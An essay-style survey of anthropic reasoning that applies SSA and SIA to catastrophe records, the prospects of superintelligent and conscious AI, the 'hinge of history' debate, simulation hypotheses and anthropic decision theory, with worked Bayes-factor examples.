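Suppose a planet's history is divided into ten periods. In each period, the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if catastrophes are rare and 50% if they are common. Every catastrophe has a 90% chance of killing everyone. We have survived all ten periods, and our records show exactly one catastrophe.

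A survivor who finds exactly one catastrophe in a record of ten periods has evidence that catastrophes are common. Planets that suffer several catastrophes almost never have survivors, so even where catastrophes are common, survivors find an average of only 0.9 in their records. The chance that a survivor finds exactly one is 39% if catastrophes are common and 10% if they are rare, a Bayes factor of 3.9 in favour of common catastrophes. If we ignore the effect of survival, the same record looks like strong evidence that catastrophes are rare, because the chance of exactly one in ten periods is 39% if they are rare and 1% if they are common, a Bayes factor of 40.

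Thomas, whose version of the simulation argument used expected frequencies, replies that our survival is evidence too. A planet has a 39% chance of surviving all ten periods if catastrophes are rare, but only a 0.25% chance if they are common. Our survival therefore favours rare catastrophes by a factor of 154. Dividing this by the factor of 3.9 in the other direction gives 40, the same result as ignoring the selection effect.

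Whether we may count our survival as evidence depends on the self-locating principle, the reference class and the number of planets. For the wide reference class in the table, we assume that each inhabited planet has the same population in every period.

| | Bayes factor |
|---|---|
| SIA | 40 for rare |
| SSA, only one planet | 40 for rare |
| SSA, very many planets, everyone who has lived on them | 12 for rare |
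| SSA, very many planets, only people alive after all ten periods | 3.9 for common |

If there is only one planet, it might easily have had no survivors, so our existence is informative even under SSA. If there are very many planets, some will have survivors on either hypothesis, and the shadow remains only if the reference class excludes everyone who died earlier. Excluding them is natural for asteroid impacts long before humans evolved, but harder to defend for nuclear crises, since people like us were alive before each one. Thomas is therefore right that the shadow largely disappears, although someone who assumes a large universe and defends the narrow reference class can consistently keep it.

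SIA and SSA with the narrow class give opposite results on the two arguments in this section. SIA removes the shadow over past dangers but, if we leave out simulations, favours a late filter. SSA keeps the shadow but gives no reason to expect a late filter. SIA's two results are compatible because it favours whatever allows many civilizations to reach our stage, which includes a safe past but not a safe future. If asteroids are as frequent in the future as they were in the past, our survival is reassuring about both, so a late filter would have to be something that begins at about our level of technology.

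Two conclusions therefore depend on the choice of principle and reference class: that extinction is more likely than ordinary evidence suggests, and that our records understate past dangers. Under any choice, traces of many dead civilizations would be a bad sign, and an AI that visibly expands cannot be the filter. None of the principles lets us estimate the danger from advanced AI from our record of surviving asteroids and wars, because that danger was absent from all the periods we have survived.

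## Testing arguments from our being human and living before advanced AI

If civilization spreads from Earth into space, nearly everyone who ever lives will live later than us, and most of them may be digital minds. Being human and alive this early then looks extraordinarily unlikely. *The Meta-Anthropic Argument* accepts that somebody had to be among the first humans, but still asks "why me?" One response is to give up an assumption about the future so that our position is no longer surprising. Several arguments about AI do this, but they differ in which assumption they drop.

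### Pereira's argument against superintelligent AI

Pereira (2017) argues in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* that we will probably never build an AI that exceeds the cleverest human by as much as that human exceeds a mouse. He uses SSA with the widest class of minds, all conscious observers at all times and places.

Animals cause a problem for this class even before AI comes in. If many animals are conscious, humans are a tiny minority of the observers on Earth, so we are already untypical. Pereira therefore weights each observer-moment by the size of the mind that has it. He compares this to the Earth's surface, where water is more typical than land although there are more countries than oceans. His argument then has three premises:

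1. If we create one superintelligent AI, many will follow.
2. If there are many, their minds will make up most of all conscious experience.
3. Our own minds are probably fairly typical of conscious experience, so such AIs probably do not make up most of it.

He concludes that we will probably not create even one. A single enormous AI would not change the conclusion, since its mind could outweigh ours the way many smaller minds would.

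Pereira considers two ways to avoid his conclusion. First, future computers might run simulations of people instead of superintelligent minds, but he doubts that the simulated people would have enough experience in total to outweigh the AIs. Second, digital computers might be unable to have experiences, as the philosopher John Searle has argued. Pereira replies that neurons also fire without understanding anything, and that engineers could copy biology if they had to. He does not identify any obstacle to building superintelligent AI. His conclusion also covers every civilization in the universe, so it allows a few to build superintelligent AI as long as most do not.

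The result depends heavily on how we measure the size of a mind. Suppose insects are conscious and we measure size by counting neurons. Shulman and Bostrom put the number of insect neurons alive at any time at 10^24, so 400 million years of insects come to 4×10^32 neuron-years of experience. If 10^20 digital minds the size of a human brain each ran for 30 years, they would add about 3×10^32. Our being human would then favour a future without them by a factor of less than 2. If each digital mind were a million times larger, the factor would be about 750,000.

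Pereira hopes for a measure of how much consciousness a system has, like the phi used in one theory of consciousness, but admits that we don't yet know whether humans have enough experience to be typical. Premise 3 is a guess until someone has such a measure.

### Will future AI be unconscious?

A forum post, *The Anthropic Principle Tells Us That AGI Will Not Be Conscious*, starts from the same surprise but drops a different assumption, that future AI will be conscious. If conscious AIs are going to fill the future, an observer should expect to be one of them. We are not, so perhaps the AIs that fill the future will have no experiences. The author calls the post a musing and thinks it more likely that this kind of reasoning is a bad way to predict the future.

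We can see how strong the evidence is by ignoring animals and comparing two futures that start at even odds. In the first, 10^11 humans are the only conscious minds that ever exist. The second also contains 10^20 conscious digital minds, all of whom know they are digital.

- Under SSA with all minds in the reference class, being human is certain in the first future and has a probability of about 10^−9 in the second. The evidence favours the first by a billion to one.
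- Under SSA with only humans in the class, being human is certain in both, so the odds stay even.
- Under SIA, the larger population cancels this factor of a billion, as it did in the doomsday argument, and the odds stay even.

A commenter on the post does the same calculation with 10^50 AIs and objects to the first result. If both universes existed, half of all humans would live in the one with conscious AI, and all of them would be almost certain that they didn't. Another commenter replies that only one observer in 10^39 would be wrong, since the AIs would all be right. Both counts are correct, but the AIs' success gives a human no reason to trust the method, because each AI knows that it is a conscious AI and therefore knows which universe it is in.

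Including digital minds in the class also causes the same problem as including Eve's descendants. If a company will create the 10^20 digital minds unless a fair coin lands heads 20 times in a row, this class gives odds of nearly 1,000 to 1 in favour of 20 heads.

Someone who rejects that result can include only their peers in the reference class, as Eve could. That class leaves out digital minds that know how many digital minds there are, but it would include any that were still wondering, so it doesn't exclude minds just for being digital.

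### How many digital minds should we expect?

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people with expertise in digital minds, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible and a 73% chance that someone will eventually create them. The median estimates for their creation were 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Caviola and Saad point out that the sample probably overrepresented people who take digital minds seriously.

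They also asked how fast the population of digital minds would grow if the first one were a machine-learning system created by 2040. Respondents measured that population by its total capacity to be benefited or harmed, compared with that of humans. The median answers were five years to match a billion humans and ten years to match a trillion.

Suppose you are 73% confident in a future with a trillion digital minds, and otherwise expect none. A trillion is ten times the number of humans who have ever been born. If the reference class includes all minds, SSA lowers your confidence to about 20%. If you had instead been 73% confident in 10^20 digital minds, it would fall to about three in a billion. Oddly, the more digital minds experts predict, the less probable their prediction becomes under this reasoning.

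These figures assume that we can count digital minds as we count people. One respondent in the survey asked where an individual digital mind begins and ends, and suggested that today's language models might have small amounts of experience scattered over a great many moments. The choice of unit can greatly change the result. If human lives have lasted about 30 years on average, 10^11 people have had about 10^20 seconds of experience. If each of the 10^20 digital minds runs for only one second, their total is about the same. Being human then favours the future without digital minds by a billion to one if we count lives, but by only two to one if we count seconds of experience.

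### One surprise, many explanations

Someone who accepts the wide class still cannot tell from the surprise alone why there are so few minds unlike ours. The table compares five futures, each with 10^11 real humans. The first and last also contain 10^20 conscious digital minds. The priors are illustrative.

| Future | Prior | SSA, all minds | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious digital minds, none with lives like ours | 60% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
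| Nobody manages to build advanced AI | 5% | 17% | Almost 0 |
| Advanced AI spreads but is not conscious | 15% | 50% | Almost 0 |
| People choose to create very few conscious digital minds | 10% | 33% | Almost 0 |
| Conscious digital minds, 1% of them living simulated human lives | 10% | 0.3% | Almost 100% |

Under SSA with all minds in the class, the first future becomes very improbable, and nearly all of its credence goes to the next three. Unconscious AI remains three times as probable as no advanced AI, as it was before the update. Someone who is sure that computers can be conscious would give unconscious AI (the third row) almost no credence and conclude that there will be few digital minds. If they were instead sure that computers can't be conscious, they would conclude, with Searle, that digital minds are missing because machines don't have minds. Both conclusions depend on a view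 about consciousness that the person already held.

Under SIA, the last row is the most probable, because we could be any of its 10^18 simulated people. This is the simulation argument again, and it requires that somebody will simulate lives like ours. Under SSA with a reference class of people who have experiences like ours, all the credences stay at their priors. On this view, the surprise is evidence only that we had chosen the wrong class.

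### Do we live at the most influential time?

In a 2019 post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, the philosopher William MacAskill raises a similar doubt about how important we are. Many people who worry about the long-term future think this century could decide it, either because humanity might go extinct or because a superintelligent AI might permanently set the values that govern civilization. MacAskill says many of them think there is a more than 10% chance that ours is the most influential time ever.

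In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) argues that this is far too high. He measures influence by how much good one could expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly rather than investing them for later. Under SSA, your prior probability of being among the million most influential people is a million divided by the number of people. If 10^24 people are still to come, that is one in 10^18. Even with only 10^14, it is one in 100 million, and raising it to 10% would take a Bayes factor of about 10 million. A randomized trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance provides a Bayes factor of about 3.

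He adds that the claim is fishy as well as improbable. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is improbable, but if the cards come out in perfect order, we suspect that nobody shuffled them. Likewise, if you seem to be one of the most influential people ever, it is more likely that you have reasoned badly. The Chinese statesman Li Si made a similar claim more than 2,000 years ago, when he urged his ruler to seize "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

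MacAskill accepts the self-indication assumption (SIA), which cancels the doomsday argument but not his own, because he assumes a huge future and asks about our place in it.

### What the prior should be

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that we don't know how many people there will be. The prior should then be the average of 1/N over the possible futures, where N is the population in millions, and this can be far larger than 1 divided by the average N. If there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, that possibility alone gives each of us about a 1 in 77,000 chance of being among the million most influential people from now on. This is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure of one in 10^18.

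Mogensen also points out that MacAskill's version of the claim assumes that humanity will survive to settle the stars. If we knew that, we would have no reason to work on preventing extinction this century. But people who call our time the hinge of history usually mean that our survival is in doubt.

This reply raises the prior, but nearly all of the 1 in 77,000 comes from futures in which we are the last generation, so evidence that we are unusually influential would also be evidence for extinction. *Doomsday rings twice* (Mogensen 2019) develops this into a second doomsday argument. Suppose there will be either 10^11 or 10^14 humans in total, and either way the 10 billion who live through the present dangerous period are the most important. A random human has a 1 in 10 chance of being one of them if the total is 10^11, and a 1 in 10,000 chance if it is 10^14. The Bayes factor for the smaller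 total is therefore 1,000, which raises a 5% credence in it to 98%, the same update as with birth ranks.

Mogensen thinks the birth-rank argument fails because we already know that we live at a place and time that would be occupied whichever future is true, but he argues that our importance is still evidence. A simplified case shows how this could be so even under SIA. Suppose history has either 10 periods or 10,000, all with equal populations, and exactly one period decides everything that follows. If you know only that you live in the tenth period, SIA leaves the two histories at their prior odds. You then learn that the tenth period is the decisive one. If every period was equally likely to be decisive, the probability of this was 1/10 in the short history and 1/10,000 in the long one, so it favours the short history by a factor of 1,000.

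But that calculation relies on an assumption about how history works, which does not follow from either SSA or SIA. Suppose the decisive event is the invention of some technology, which has a 1 in 10 chance of coming in the tenth period however long history lasts. The Bayes factor is then 1. Mogensen's own response is to become much less confident that we can affect the long-run future at all.

There are good reasons to think that decisive events tend to come early, since extinction and a permanent lock-in of values can each happen only once. If the chance of such an event is 1% per century until it happens, the first century has a 1% chance of being the decisive one and the hundredth only 0.37%. The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed building such a tendency into the prior. MacAskill objects that Ord's prior depends heavily on the reference class and would have predicted that the most influential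 people lived long ago. He prefers to treat the reasons for expecting early influence as evidence instead.

The strength of these reasons matters more than where we put them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the million most influential people are all among the first 10^11 humans. Then anyone who knows only that they are one of those 10^11 has at least a one in a million chance of being one of the most influential. That is a trillion times the original prior of one in 10^18, and the increase comes from an undisputed fact about our birth rank.

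MacAskill accepts several reasons of this kind. We live on a single planet, where one group can still affect everyone, and the economy is growing at a rate that can't last. Even at 2% a year, after 10,000 years the economy would be so large that its share per atom in the galaxy would be 10^19 times the size of today's whole economy. He thinks these facts make it likely that the most influential people will live within the next few thousand years. But the facts don't show that those people are alive now, and he expects later generations to know more and therefore use resources better.

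### What AI adds to the evidence

In 2020 MacAskill described the case for a decisive century as a set of informal arguments. By 2025 he had changed his mind about much of this. He told the careers organization 80,000 Hours in an interview that people who reasoned in detail about how things work had repeatedly made better predictions than those who assumed long-run trends would continue. His examples included the coronavirus pandemic, solar power and AI.

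He also pointed to new evidence about AI, such as rapid growth in computing power and models that did well on tests of machine-learning research. One of his reasons, that investment in AI was rising from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, applies to only a few years in history because such a rise can happen only once. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) accordingly considers how to prepare for a century of technological progress in a decade.

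Evidence like this can overcome a very low prior more easily than the comparison with a medical trial suggests. Ten independent observations that each favour a hypothesis by a factor of 5 together favour it by a factor of nearly 10 million. Observations about AI are not independent, because many of them reflect a single trend in computing power, so their combined factor is smaller. They also bear more directly on when advanced AI will arrive than on the claim that its arrival will permanently settle the future, which still rests mostly on argument.

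### Do prominent people have more reason to think they are simulated?

Some people respond to the surprise of being important by doubting that they are real. A forum post, *Updating towards the simulation hypothesis because you think about AI*, addresses people who work on AI safety. If you are one of the first 1,000 people trying to influence the creation of superintelligence, out of 100 billion humans so far, your chance of being in that position looks like one in 100 million. But a superintelligent AI might run many simulations of how AIs arise, to learn what other AIs exist in the universe. It would save effort by simulating mainly the people who affected the outcome. If so, your position is much less surprising. The author admits that this step is shaky.

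A commenter objects that everyone is special in some way. A man called Alex has no reason to think he is simulated just because few people are called Alex. A rare property is evidence of being simulated only if it is more common among simulated people than among real ones, and in a simulation of everybody it would be equally rare.

Bostrom discusses the same inference in his FAQ, under the question "What if one is Elon Musk?" Simulators might run partial simulations in which only a few key figures are conscious, probably people who mattered to history. Prominent people would then have an additional reason to think they are simulated, although he calls the reasoning "murky". In Max Raskin's *Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2026), he said he did not think it was "a huge effect". Felton (2026) reported the remark in *You Should Believe We Are In A Simulation More If You Are* and noted that it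 applies only if some people are left out of the simulations.

The size of the effect depends on the mix of full and partial simulations. In the table, a full simulation contains everyone and a partial one contains only the prominent people.

| Simulations for each real history | Ordinary person's credence in being simulated | Prominent person's credence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 full | 50% | 50% |
| 1 full and 1,000 partial | 50% | 99.9% |
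| 1,000 full and 1,000 partial | 99.9% | 99.95% |

Bostrom's judgement fits the last row, where everyone already has a strong reason to think they are simulated, but the effect is very large in the middle row.

We don't know which row is right, or whether there are any simulations, so the choice of principle matters again. Suppose a world with no simulations is as likely as one with a million partial simulations, each containing 1,000 prominent people. Both worlds have 10 billion real people. A prominent person who uses SIA becomes almost certain of being simulated. So does one who uses SSA with everyone in the reference class, because prominent people are a far larger share of the population in the second world. If the class includes only prominent people, SSA gives a probability of about 50%, because being prominent is then equally expected in both worlds.

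All three answers assume a 50% prior for a very specific kind of simulation, and nobody has much evidence about what simulators would want. One commenter on the forum post sees no reason for an AI to simulate such inefficient minds.

MacAskill's simpler explanation is that people misjudge their own importance. If one in a thousand of the roughly 100 billion humans who have ever lived wrongly believed that they were helping to decide the fate of the world, that is 100 million people. They would outnumber the 1,000 people who really are helping to decide it by 100,000 to 1. Someone who works at a leading AI company has better evidence than most of the 100 million did, but they should check that evidence before doubting that they are real.

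## Deciding what to do when the principles disagree

People who can't settle whether they are simulated, or how long their civilization will last, still have to act. Ordinarily, your credence is enough to determine how much you should pay for a bet. If you are 2/3 confident that a coin landed tails, you should pay up to about 67p for a coupon worth £1 on tails. But when copies of you face the same bet, they will accept it if you do, because they reason the same way. How much you should pay then also depends on whether you count the results of their choices along with your own, and on how much you care about the copies.

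### A bet for Sleeping Beauty

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2011) offers Sleeping Beauty a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. She gets the offer every time she wakes, which is once on heads and twice on tails. On Sunday she can work out the best plan. If she always buys at a price of £x, she loses x on heads and makes 2(1 − x) on tails, an average of 1 − 1.5x, so the plan makes money on average at any price below about 67p (two-thirds of a pound).

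When Beauty wakes, the most she would pay depends on her decision theory as well as her credence. Under causal decision theory, she counts only what her choice causes, which is one purchase. Under evidential decision theory, she counts everything she would expect to be true if she made that choice. She knows she will choose the same way at every awakening, so on tails she counts two purchases. The table gives the highest price she would pay.

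| | Counts this purchase only | Counts both purchases on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer | 50p | 67p |
| Thirder | 67p | 80p |

A halfer who counts both purchases bets exactly like a thirder who counts one, so we can't work out Beauty's credence from her bets. A thirder who counts both makes a mistake, because she uses the extra tails awakening twice, first to raise her credence in tails from 1/2 to 2/3 and then to double her winnings. She buys at 75p, making 50p on tails and losing 75p on heads, an average loss of 12.5p. Anyone who combines SIA with concern for what their copies do can make the same mistake on a larger scale.

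*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) generalizes part of this table. If Beauty's total winnings are the sum of separate bets, a thirder who uses causal decision theory always maximizes her expected total, while a halfer who uses it sometimes does not. The restriction matters because the philosopher James Shaw has designed a more complex game in which, he argues, the thirder chooses wrongly under either decision theory. The result therefore gives some support to thirding, but only for people who already want to maximize the total and count only their own choices.

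The same combination also helps with Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if it expects you to take only that box and leave a second one containing $1,000. Causal decision theory normally recommends taking both boxes, since the prediction has already been made. But the predictor may have made it by simulating you, and you may be the simulation. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) considers a predictor that tosses a coin. On heads it fills the box at random, and on tails it simulates you and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. A thirder has a credence of 1/3 in being the simulation. Taking one box gains $1,000,000 if you are the simulation and loses $1,000 if you aren't, so it is better by about $333,000 on average, and it is also what you would have planned in advance.

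Cooper and colleagues extend this to cases where nobody runs a simulation but something in the world depends on your choice. Under certain conditions, mainly that this dependence is smooth, a suitable version of thirding always allows the best advance plan. If the dependence can jump suddenly, then in some cases no reasonable theory of self-location guarantees this.

### Choosing a policy without a self-locating credence

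Since different credences can lead to the same bets, Armstrong proposes to do without them. His anthropic decision theory works as follows:

1. Give each possible world the probability an outsider would give it. For Beauty, heads and tails each get 1/2.
2. Work out which other people's decisions go together with yours.
3. For each policy, calculate how good the result would be in each world, by your own values, if all of you followed it.
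4. Choose the policy with the best expected result.

For Beauty, this follows from the assumption that on Sunday she can commit her later selves to a plan. People whom a machine creates after the coin toss could not have made a plan beforehand, so Armstrong also assumes that the history of a problem should not affect the decision. For selfish people, he must also assume that only the available combinations of choices and their value to each person matter.

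If the people involved are not identical, they can look for a belief about how their choices are connected that comes true if they all hold it. Suppose two similar prisoners must each decide whether to betray the other. Believing they will choose alike leads both to stay silent, which confirms the belief, while believing they will choose differently leads both to betray, which refutes it.

The answer now depends on what you value. The table again gives the highest price for the coupon.

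| What you value | Highest price |
|---|---|
| An impersonal cause, or total welfare | 67p |
| Average welfare among your awakenings | 50p |
| Average welfare among your awakenings and one other person | 57p |
| Average welfare in a very large population | Just under 67p |
| Yourself, but nobody who might have existed in your place | 67p |
| Yourself, or whoever exists in your place | 50p |

The last two rows come from a version in which heads creates one of two possible people at random and tails creates both. If you care only about your own body, you place no value on the half of the heads cases in which you don't exist, so heads matters less and you pay more. If you also care about the person who would have replaced you, you count all the heads cases. Armstrong doubts that selfishness is a stable idea, because people who could redefine it would have a motive to do so.

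The Presumptuous Philosopher looks less strange when he has to bet. Armstrong supposes that a small universe contains one philosopher and a large universe contains a trillion trillion. If the philosopher values total welfare, he should accept odds of a trillion trillion to one on the large universe, because all the others will make the same bet and he values their winnings too. Armstrong says a selfish philosopher should bet at even odds, but by Armstrong's own distinction, this holds only if he also cares about whoever exists in his place.

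The doomsday argument reappears in a similar way. Suppose an event X would increase the number of people who ever live from 2×10^11 to 2×10^14. X and an unrelated event Y each have a probability of 1/2, and you can choose to receive £1 if X happens or £1 if Y happens. Someone who values the total is indifferent, but someone who values the average prefers the second offer by a factor of about 500, because £1 raises the average more when fewer people share it. They act as if they expected doom, although they give survival the same probability as everyone else.

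### Has the arbitrary choice gone?

The 57p in the table corresponds to the credence in tails, 4/7, that SSA gives Beauty when her reference class includes one awakening of somebody else. The two match for any number of other people. Armstrong himself points out that the group whose average welfare you care about now plays the role of the reference class, and it is just as hard to say where that group should end.

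So the arbitrary choice is now a choice of values. This is an improvement for making decisions, because people already need values to decide anything and can defend them on other grounds. Few people value average happiness once they notice that creating a happy person could then be bad merely because others are happier. Someone with settled values doesn't also have to choose a reference class, as long as they don't adjust those values to get the conclusion they want.

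But the approach doesn't help someone who only wants to know whether humanity will die out soon. It also needs an outsider's probabilities and a way to decide whose choices are linked to yours. Armstrong shows that it works in an infinite world if your values are bounded or you have finitely many options, but someone who wants to add up welfare over infinitely many copies still needs a measure.

### Near-term help and the far future

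Many people who want to do as much good as possible focus on the far future because many more people may live then. Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, argues that simulations weaken this case. If most copies of us live in simulations that end within a few centuries, most of them have no far future to influence. But when we help someone now, our copies do the same, which multiplies the good we do.

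His calculation uses five quantities:

- E is the amount of conscious experience on Earth over the next century or two.
- N is the average amount that a civilization about to colonize space will later run on its computers.
- F is the fraction of N that goes into simulating planets at our stage.
- T is how much more it matters to influence a unit of future experience than a unit of present experience, for instance because future experience may be more intense.
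- D is a discount for the difficulty of influencing the far future.

In simplified form, the argument has four steps:

1. For each real planet at our stage, with experience E, there are simulated planets with total experience F × N. The chance that we are real is therefore E/(E + FN).
2. Near-term help works whether or not we are real, so its value is proportional to E.
3. Far-future work succeeds only if we are real, so its expected value is proportional to NTD × E/(E + FN).
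4. Dividing the second value by the first gives the advantage of far-future work, TD/(E/N + F).

E/N may be below 10^−30, so the advantage is close to TD/F unless F is also extremely small. Making the future larger then hardly strengthens the case for it, because a larger future also contains more simulations.

Tomasik sets T at 10^4 to allow for the possibility that 0.01% of future experience is 10^8 times as intense as ours. He sets D at 10^−3, dividing by ten because we don't know which actions will help and by a hundred because later generations may override them. He sets F at 10^−6, assuming that one part in 10,000 of future experience goes into simulating the past and that 1% of that simulates our period. With these values, the far future is still 10^7 times as important. Without simulations, and with E/N at 10^−30, the figure would have been 10^31.

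He calls this a rough calculation, and other plausible inputs reverse its result. If T is 1, D is 10^−4 and F is 10^−3, near-term help is ten times as important.

One might reply that we should act as if we were real, since we can affect so much only if we are. Whether this works depends on how we count our copies. Suppose there is a 1% chance that F is 10^−6 and otherwise nobody runs simulations. Keep Tomasik's other numbers, and assume that each Earth, real or simulated, contains one copy of you and that the reference class for SSA is people at our stage.

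| | Advantage of far-future work |
|---|---|
| SSA, counting only your own effects | 10^31 |
| SSA, counting your copies' effects | 10^9 |
| SIA, counting only your own effects | 10^9 |
| SIA, counting your copies' effects | 10^7 |

The reply works only in the top row. Tomasik rejects that row because your copies' near-term help also adds up to an enormous total if the simulations exist. The two middle rows give the same answer for the same reason that the halfer and thirder could agree on 67p. The bottom row counts the copies twice, and so treats a 1% chance of simulations as a certainty. Someone who valued average instead of total welfare would also object to multiplying by the number of copies.

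Near-term help could also have side effects that we can't see. Tomasik wants to reduce the suffering of wild animals, and one way is to replace lawns with gravel so that fewer insects live there. But if having 10% fewer animals made each simulation take 10% less computation, the simulators might run more simulations, and the total suffering would hardly change. He considers this an important worry.

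### What the simulators might want

Bostrom thinks the simulation hypothesis doesn't have very radical implications for how we should live. He advises people to behave roughly as they would if they were real, for example by sleeping enough and treating others kindly. Hanson has suggested that simulated people should live more for today and try to be entertaining, so that the simulators keep watching. Bostrom replies that such considerations are weak and that other considerations partly cancel them.

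Bostrom makes an exception for superintelligent AI. In his draft *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), he argues that we probably share the cosmos with far more powerful beings, who might be simulators, distant civilizations, other superintelligences or gods. If these beings follow common norms, we may have both moral and selfish reasons to build a superintelligence that respects them. We would be like newcomers to a country, who should not assume that their customs must prevail. The superintelligence might also choose differently if it thought simulators were watching it.

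Bostrom tentatively infers that these beings would dislike delays that make us much less likely to ever build superintelligence. A six-month pause by a leading developer to check its safety measures poses little risk of this, since competitors will catch up, but a global ban of the same length might become permanent. He is unsure whether they would find superintelligence more or less agreeable if we built it sooner.

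The proposal doesn't contradict his general advice, because one decision about AI could matter a great deal even if daily life stays the same. But it depends on guesses about the motives of beings we have never observed. *What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that the proposal's assumptions about how advanced AIs and aliens think need better support. This is a strong objection to using the proposal to set the pace of AI development, but it matters less for the modest suggestion that a superintelligence should be cooperative.

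Other guesses about simulators lead to opposite advice. Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, list ten reasons why a simulation might end, and consider an overloaded computer the most likely. They expect simulators to shut down many worlds like ours soon after a superintelligence appears, because it might run its own simulations. If they are right, simulated people have a reason to delay superintelligence. Their forecast that most simulations will end within a few hundred years also relies partly on Gott's version of the doomsday argument, which has the problem of an unstated prior.

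*The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* (Greene 2018) focuses on actions that might cause a simulation to be shut down. Margaret, a computer scientist, writes a program that simulates her past life millions of times and ends any simulation in which the simulated Margaret runs the program herself. Suppose running it is worth 1 to her if she is real and −1 if she is simulated. Under evidential decision theory she should not run it, because choosing to run it is evidence that she is simulated. Under causal decision theory her decision is unstable, because the surer she becomes that she will run the program, the more reason she has not to, and vice versa.

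If being shut down were 1,000 times as bad as the results are good, she should refuse unless her credence in being simulated was below about 0.1%. Greene provisionally concludes that we should not run ancestor simulations, and that we are probably not in one, since others in our position would refrain too. Like Harris's argument for abstention, the second conclusion fails if even a few civilizations take the risk. Turchin and colleagues expect that some non-human simulators in a large universe would take it.

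Greene also warns against experiments to test whether we are simulated, such as looking for signs of a computational grid in cosmic rays. We would learn little from a negative result, and a positive one might make the simulation useless for historical research. But the simulators might be interested in what people do after such a discovery, especially if the simulators wonder whether they are simulated themselves. Discussing the subject seems safe. Slate Star Codex's *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019) argues that simulators should expect a realistic civilization to develop ideas about simulation, just as it develops science and religion. Greene agrees that philosophy is different from experiments, because unsimulated people would philosophize in the same way.

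### Acting without settling the principle

The simplest way to handle the disagreement is to average the principles' credences, weighted by your confidence in each principle. With the numbers used earlier for the doomsday argument, the credence that humanity will have a large future is 95% under SIA and just under 2% under SSA with all humans as the reference class. If you are 95% confident in SSA and 5% confident in SIA, your average credence is 6.5%. Nearly three quarters of that comes from SIA, so a project that is valuable only in a large future gets most of its expected value from a principle you think is probably wrong.

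Averaging the value of actions causes a worse problem. Suppose there is a 1% chance that each real Earth has a billion short simulations, and otherwise there are none. A long-term project would help 1,000 people on the real Earth only, while a near-term project would help ten people on every Earth. If you use SSA and count only your own effects, the long-term project helps an expected 990 people and the near-term project helps 10. If you count your copies' effects, the expected numbers are 1,000 for the long-term project and 100 million for the near-term one. If you give the second view a credence of one in 10,000, the near-term project has the higher average, at about 10,000 people compared with 990.

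The second view's figures could equally measure help *per copy*. Dividing both by the expected number of copies, about 10 million, doesn't change which project that view favours, but the average now favours the long-term project by about 990 to 10. The result depends on a choice of unit that neither view determines. Tomasik mentions a similar difficulty, known as the two-envelopes problem, for people who are unsure whether simulated minds matter morally.

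It is safer to look for actions that every principle supports. Beauty should buy the coupon at 45p and refuse it at 85p, whatever her credence, decision theory or values. At 60p the principles disagree, so she still has to choose between them. In Tomasik's framework, preventing a catastrophe this century saves people now, including in every simulation that lasts long enough to face the same danger, and protects the far future if we are real. Agreement on values is harder to get, since Tomasik prioritizes reducing suffering and would probably prefer that nobody colonized space.

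For the remaining cases, one can limit how much influence these arguments have. Tomasik suggests treating one's moral views as a parliament, in which the members who care about simulated people get some say without controlling everything. Carlsmith discusses a metaphor from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, a "train to crazy town" on which each philosophical argument takes the passengers to a stranger conclusion. People who focus on the far future have already accepted arguments that multiply small probabilities by huge numbers, so they can't consistently reject the simulation argument merely because it sounds odd.

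People can limit an argument's share of a budget without calling the argument wrong. If they reserve 10% for it and it is mistaken, they lose at most that 10%. The figure is arbitrary, but halving it moves only 5% of the budget, whereas changing the unit in the last example moves all of it.
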